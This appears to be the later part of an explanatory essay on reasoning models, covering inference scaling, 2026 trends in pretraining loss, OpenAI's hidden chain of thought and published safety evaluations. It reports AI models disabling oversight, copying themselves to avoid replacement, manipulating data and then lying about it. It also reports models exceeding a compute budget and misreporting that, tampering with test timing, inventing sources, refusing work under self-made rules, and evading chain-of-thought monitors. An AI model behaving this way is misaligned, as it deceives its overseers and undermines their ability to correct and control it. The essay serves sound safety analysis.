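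Other effects in this scenario are more reassuring. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on launch day. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers time to study them. o3-preview's larger ARC-AGI run already cost an estimated $4,560 a task. Stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be worth less to a thief who still had to pay for the compute to run the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would matter less for the same reason. But access would become less equal, since people with more money could buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that thought longest.

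If companies instead use the compute in training, as Gwern expected, most of these reassurances no longer hold. The final model may be cheap to run, so it can spread quickly. Its total training compute would exceed the EU threshold, but the resulting duties apply only when a company puts the model on the market. A company could develop several generations of models before anyone outside knew. Ord therefore favoured requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

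Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), is more cautious. He now writes that longer thinking "complicates" thresholds, where he had earlier described it as "breaking" them, and that it "somewhat" reduces the value of stolen or open weights. He adds that thresholds need not be abandoned, since the models with the most training compute can also think longer and will probably remain the most capable. He also identifies a danger that the February version had missed. Someone who wants help with a single attack, such as making a biological weapon, needs to pay for only a few questions, so high running costs offer little protection. He notes that nobody had yet seen a company get a language model to improve the way AlphaGo Zero did.

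The revision also recommends that regulators test models with generous amounts of test-time compute. The code of practice for the EU AI Act already requires developers to take test-time compute into account. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whereas SB 53 has no such option.

### What happened in 2026

Ord's forecast has held up worst on pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model (one that has had only pretraining) predicts text it has not seen. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

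Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Ord was largely right about the period he was describing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure after almost three years, so OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from reasoning and other later training. Lorica (2026) gives the clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A better base model can hardly explain that gap, which partly answers the objection to comparing models.

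The reason pretraining recovered is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and should flatten. Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its test text, taken from its own code, is a small sample. The recovery could also come from reasoning models writing better training data, as Gwern described, but loss figures alone can't confirm this.

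Broader capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. On December 5, METR researchers proposed that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, two models could score the same with short answers and far apart with long ones. In June, Noam Brown had called for developers to plot scores against test-time compute, which would make such differences visible.

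When o1 came out in 2024, Brown argued for models that think for days or weeks by asking what people would pay for a new cancer drug, better batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, arrived in November 2026, but long thinking may not fully explain AI's recent progress in mathematics. OpenAI says its major results in the subject began with a model whose loss had fallen to about 0.76.

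Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits on pretraining loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would face the difficulty Ord raised about compute thresholds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models with RL. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

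## Why did OpenAI hide the reasoning, and what did safety tests find?

Pachocki's proposal would tie the pace of AI progress to how well companies can monitor their models. Monitoring was also the first reason OpenAI gave in September 2024 for hiding o1's chain of thought from users.

When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it argued that if a chain of thought is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer, developers can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That works only if training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks compliant may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does. OpenAI therefore decided not to train its policies or users' preferences into the chain of thought. Reasoning without that training may be unfit to show, so OpenAI gave users a summary written by another model instead.

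OpenAI trained the summariser to leave out disallowed content. In a test on o1-preview, only 0.06% of cases had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer. OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to offset them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

OpenAI had also weighed user experience and competitive advantage. The commercial concern was realistic, because a competitor can train its own model on visible reasoning, as Nvidia later did with output from DeepSeek's R1.

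### Who can read the reasoning

The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought. It justifies hiding the chain from the public only if complaints about what users read would push OpenAI to clean it up through training. This is plausible for a product with millions of users, but a few outside evaluators working under agreed terms would not create that pressure.

OpenAI nevertheless withheld o1's reasoning from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that Apollo had to prompt o1 for short summaries of its reasoning instead. A model that deceives people about its actions may also give a misleading summary, so Apollo lacked the evidence that OpenAI considered valuable.

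Users had more practical objections. They paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't read, and when an answer was wrong, they couldn't check the reasoning for the mistake. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about language models, called the policy a step backwards for people building software on them.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read its model's full chain of thought when it released R1 in January 2025. However, it had trained R1 to write readable reasoning in one language, and its reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI had ruled out this kind of training, so R1's visible reasoning may have been a less faithful record of the model's thinking than the reasoning OpenAI hid.

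In 2026 OpenAI still hides the raw reasoning from ordinary users, though it has become more willing to share it with evaluators. It gave Apollo limited access to the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a joint study in 2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that AI companies in a METR pilot assessment also shared raw chains of thought. The paper recommends giving governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators such access so they can check the companies' safety claims themselves.

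OpenAI has also come to rely more on reading its models' chains of thought. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed wider use of this monitoring among the company's new safeguards.

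### OpenAI's first monitor

OpenAI's first published monitor was a GPT-4o model prompted to look for deception in o1-preview's reasoning and answers. Deception meant knowingly giving a user false information or leaving out something important. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and honest examples. OpenAI then ran it on responses to artificial ChatGPT prompts, and it flagged 811 of 102,443 chains of thought (0.79%).

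Almost half of the flagged chains, 389, contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware its answer was false. This happened mostly when a user asked for sources and the model had no internet access. In one case, a user asked for more references for brownie recipes. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that it could not retrieve web addresses and should write plausible ones, and its answer then listed pages that did not exist. Someone who saw only the answer could not have told whether the model had made a mistake or invented the pages deliberately.

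In the December system card, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.17%, or 180 chains. In about half of these, the model withheld help because of a rule it had invented, such as a ban on helping with a university application. The new rate may not be comparable with the earlier 0.79%, because OpenAI presented it as o1's but its description of the method still referred to responses from o1-preview.

Neither figure shows how many cases the monitor missed. Accuracy counts false alarms and misses together, and OpenAI did not report them separately or give the proportion of deceptive examples in its validation set. Suppose the set had 100 examples and the monitor made no false alarms, so that all 8 errors were misses:

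- If 50 examples were deceptive, the monitor caught 42 of them, or 84%. At that rate, 811 flags would imply 811 / 0.84, or about 965 deceptive chains (0.9%).
- If 10 examples were deceptive, it caught only 2, or 20%. The same 811 flags would then imply 811 / 0.20, or about 4,055 deceptive chains (4%).

The monitor's 92% accuracy is compatible with both figures. The true number could also be higher than either, because this kind of monitor can't detect deception that leaves no trace in the text. OpenAI found it encouraging that no flagged case showed the model deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request, but a model with another purpose would have more reason to keep that purpose out of the text.

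### Apollo's scheming tests

Apollo tested o1 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the model's developers or users. It gave o1 a computer task to complete without help and told it to pursue a particular goal strongly. During the task, o1 came across clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. o1 could then adopt their goal, openly continue with its own, or pretend to cooperate while working towards its own.

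The scenarios gave o1 different opportunities to scheme. In one, o1 learned that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. In another, it found memos describing plans to replace it with a new model. In a third, a simple data-processing job, it could alter the data to favour its goal. Apollo also ran versions that gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue that goal strongly.

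| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself over its replacement | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo later asked o1 what it had done, the model almost always denied its actions or made up an explanation. Even without the push, it did so in 95% of the cases where it had manipulated data. In 37% of scenarios in a separate test, o1 followed the developers' goal when it appeared to be under evaluation but switched to its own when it appeared to be in use with little oversight.

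Apollo had built these scenarios so that scheming was the best way to reach the goal, and it warned that they did not necessarily represent ordinary use. The rates therefore don't measure how often o1 deceived its customers. The higher rates are also ambiguous because o1 had been told to put one goal first and was partly following that instruction. That explanation works less well for the 6% of runs in which o1 manipulated data without the instruction. GPT-4o did none of these things under the same conditions, but a comparison with one older model can't establish that reasoning training caused the difference.

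Apollo thought a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 was not good enough at working independently, though its tests did not measure this directly. It recommended monitoring chains of thought for scheming wherever models do high-stakes work on their own, such as automated AI research.

The released o3 scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests, but OpenAI described some troubling examples in its system card. In one, o3 or o4-mini was told not to change its budget of 100 computing credits. The model raised the budget to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original budget. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for extra access, and used it anyway. Apollo thought small real-world harms were possible, for example if a model hid a mistake in its code.

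### Cheating, invented facts and jailbreaks

Reward hacking appeared in tests as early as o1-preview. In one hacking exercise, the model was supposed to break into a target machine, but a fault kept the machine from starting. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training found a misconfigured control system on the computer running the test and used it to get the answer directly. OpenAI considered this behaviour harmless, but noted that the model had gained access to more resources than intended and used them in an unexpected way.

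METR tested pre-release versions of the April 2025 o3 model and found reward hacking in about 1% of task attempts. The rate varied widely between tasks. In one, where o3 had to make a calculation run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, or 21%. It changed how the test measured time, so that slow code appeared extremely fast. METR gave successful hacks a score of zero, so they did not inflate its estimate of o3's time horizon. In its summary of METR's findings, OpenAI said that reliably detecting such cheating would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

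o3 also invented more facts about people. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public information on individuals, it gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. It gave more correct answers too, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI's explanation was that o3 simply makes more claims.

That seems to be only part of the reason. If all these figures are shares of the whole question set, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. That would make about 36% of o3's answers wrong (33 / 92), compared with 25% of o1's (16 / 63), so o3 was also less reliable when it did answer. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

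The clearest safety gain was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had taught the o1 models its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. On StrongREJECT, an academic collection of jailbreaks, GPT-4o gave safe responses 22% of the time and o1-preview 84%, counting only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each harmful request. On jailbreaks written by human testers, the rate rose from 77% for GPT-4o to 96% for o1-preview. The released o3 performed about as well as o1.

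Both of those tests used known jailbreaks, and o1 did less well when people could invent new ones. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. For malicious code, the rate was 5% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that once someone got past o1's refusals, its answers were longer and more detailed, so more of them counted as serious violations.

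### Can the reasoning be trusted?

Some safety researchers hoped at first that training reasoning models would also supervise how they reasoned. In early 2025, Ryan Kidd of the research programme MATS wrote that RL on chains of thought rewarded good reasoning steps, which seemed safer than rewarding only good results. He retracted this after other researchers objected, and came to think that more RL of this kind was bad for safety.

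The objection was that much of this RL rewards results. R1-Zero's reward, for example, did not depend on the content of its reasoning. This encourages the model to make real use of its chain of thought, but not to keep it readable. Rewarding the steps themselves can keep the text readable, but the model may then write steps that score well and reach the answer another way.

OpenAI researchers published evidence of this danger in March 2025. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, penalising particular content in the chain of thought pushes a model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. This evidence supports OpenAI's original decision not to train the reasoning.

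In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) that monitoring AI reasoning in human language offers a rare chance to spot an intent to misbehave. They warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible, and urged developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

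Even a perfectly readable chain can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen, each of which needs a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers can put a hint in the question that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.
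- The model needs the extra computation that writing tokens provides, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the chain and see whether performance falls as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the chain, and if performance falls, the exact wording was carrying something that a reader couldn't see.

A September 2025 study of o3 showed that even a large improvement can be hard to interpret. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task, in more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training. o3's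 rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

However, the models had also become more likely to notice that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the chain of thought, and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the tests. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the same training only cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI measured this differently.

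The reasoning was also sometimes hard to understand. The Decoder's article on the study reports that the models had developed their own vocabulary. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, but phrases such as "disclaim illusions" had no stable meaning. In some cases a model correctly worked out what it should do, then did something else, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have misjudged what the model did.

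In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassuring evidence that leading models were poor at changing their reasoning on request. A model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding anything from a monitor that reads it.

Test results for GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance six months later. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and said the model could control that reasoning much better than earlier models could. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that even a monitor that could read everything did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Gizmodo quotes another finding from the system card, that merely telling Astra about a monitor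 could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which it told them to try. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence therefore shows that Astra is better able to escape monitoring, but not that it does so in normal work. Even so, monitoring has become less dependable for catching the cases that other tests miss, which is its purpose.

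The debate over Astra divided people who had worked on the 2025 warning. Pachocki co-authored the warning, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has since warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to protect monitoring.

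OpenAI's original policy could not have prevented all of this, because training on the chain of thought is only one way to make it less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, while RL and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The study used these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

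This means the fall in pretraining loss during 2026 has a downside for safety. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower loss can do more without a chain of thought, and calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. Pachocki therefore has another reason to want limits on pretraining loss, which would slow one of the changes that make monitoring harder.

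Further training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on artificial documents, and monitoring improved in every case. Astra poses an additional problem, because making its reasoning more informative would not by itself make its work depend on that reasoning.
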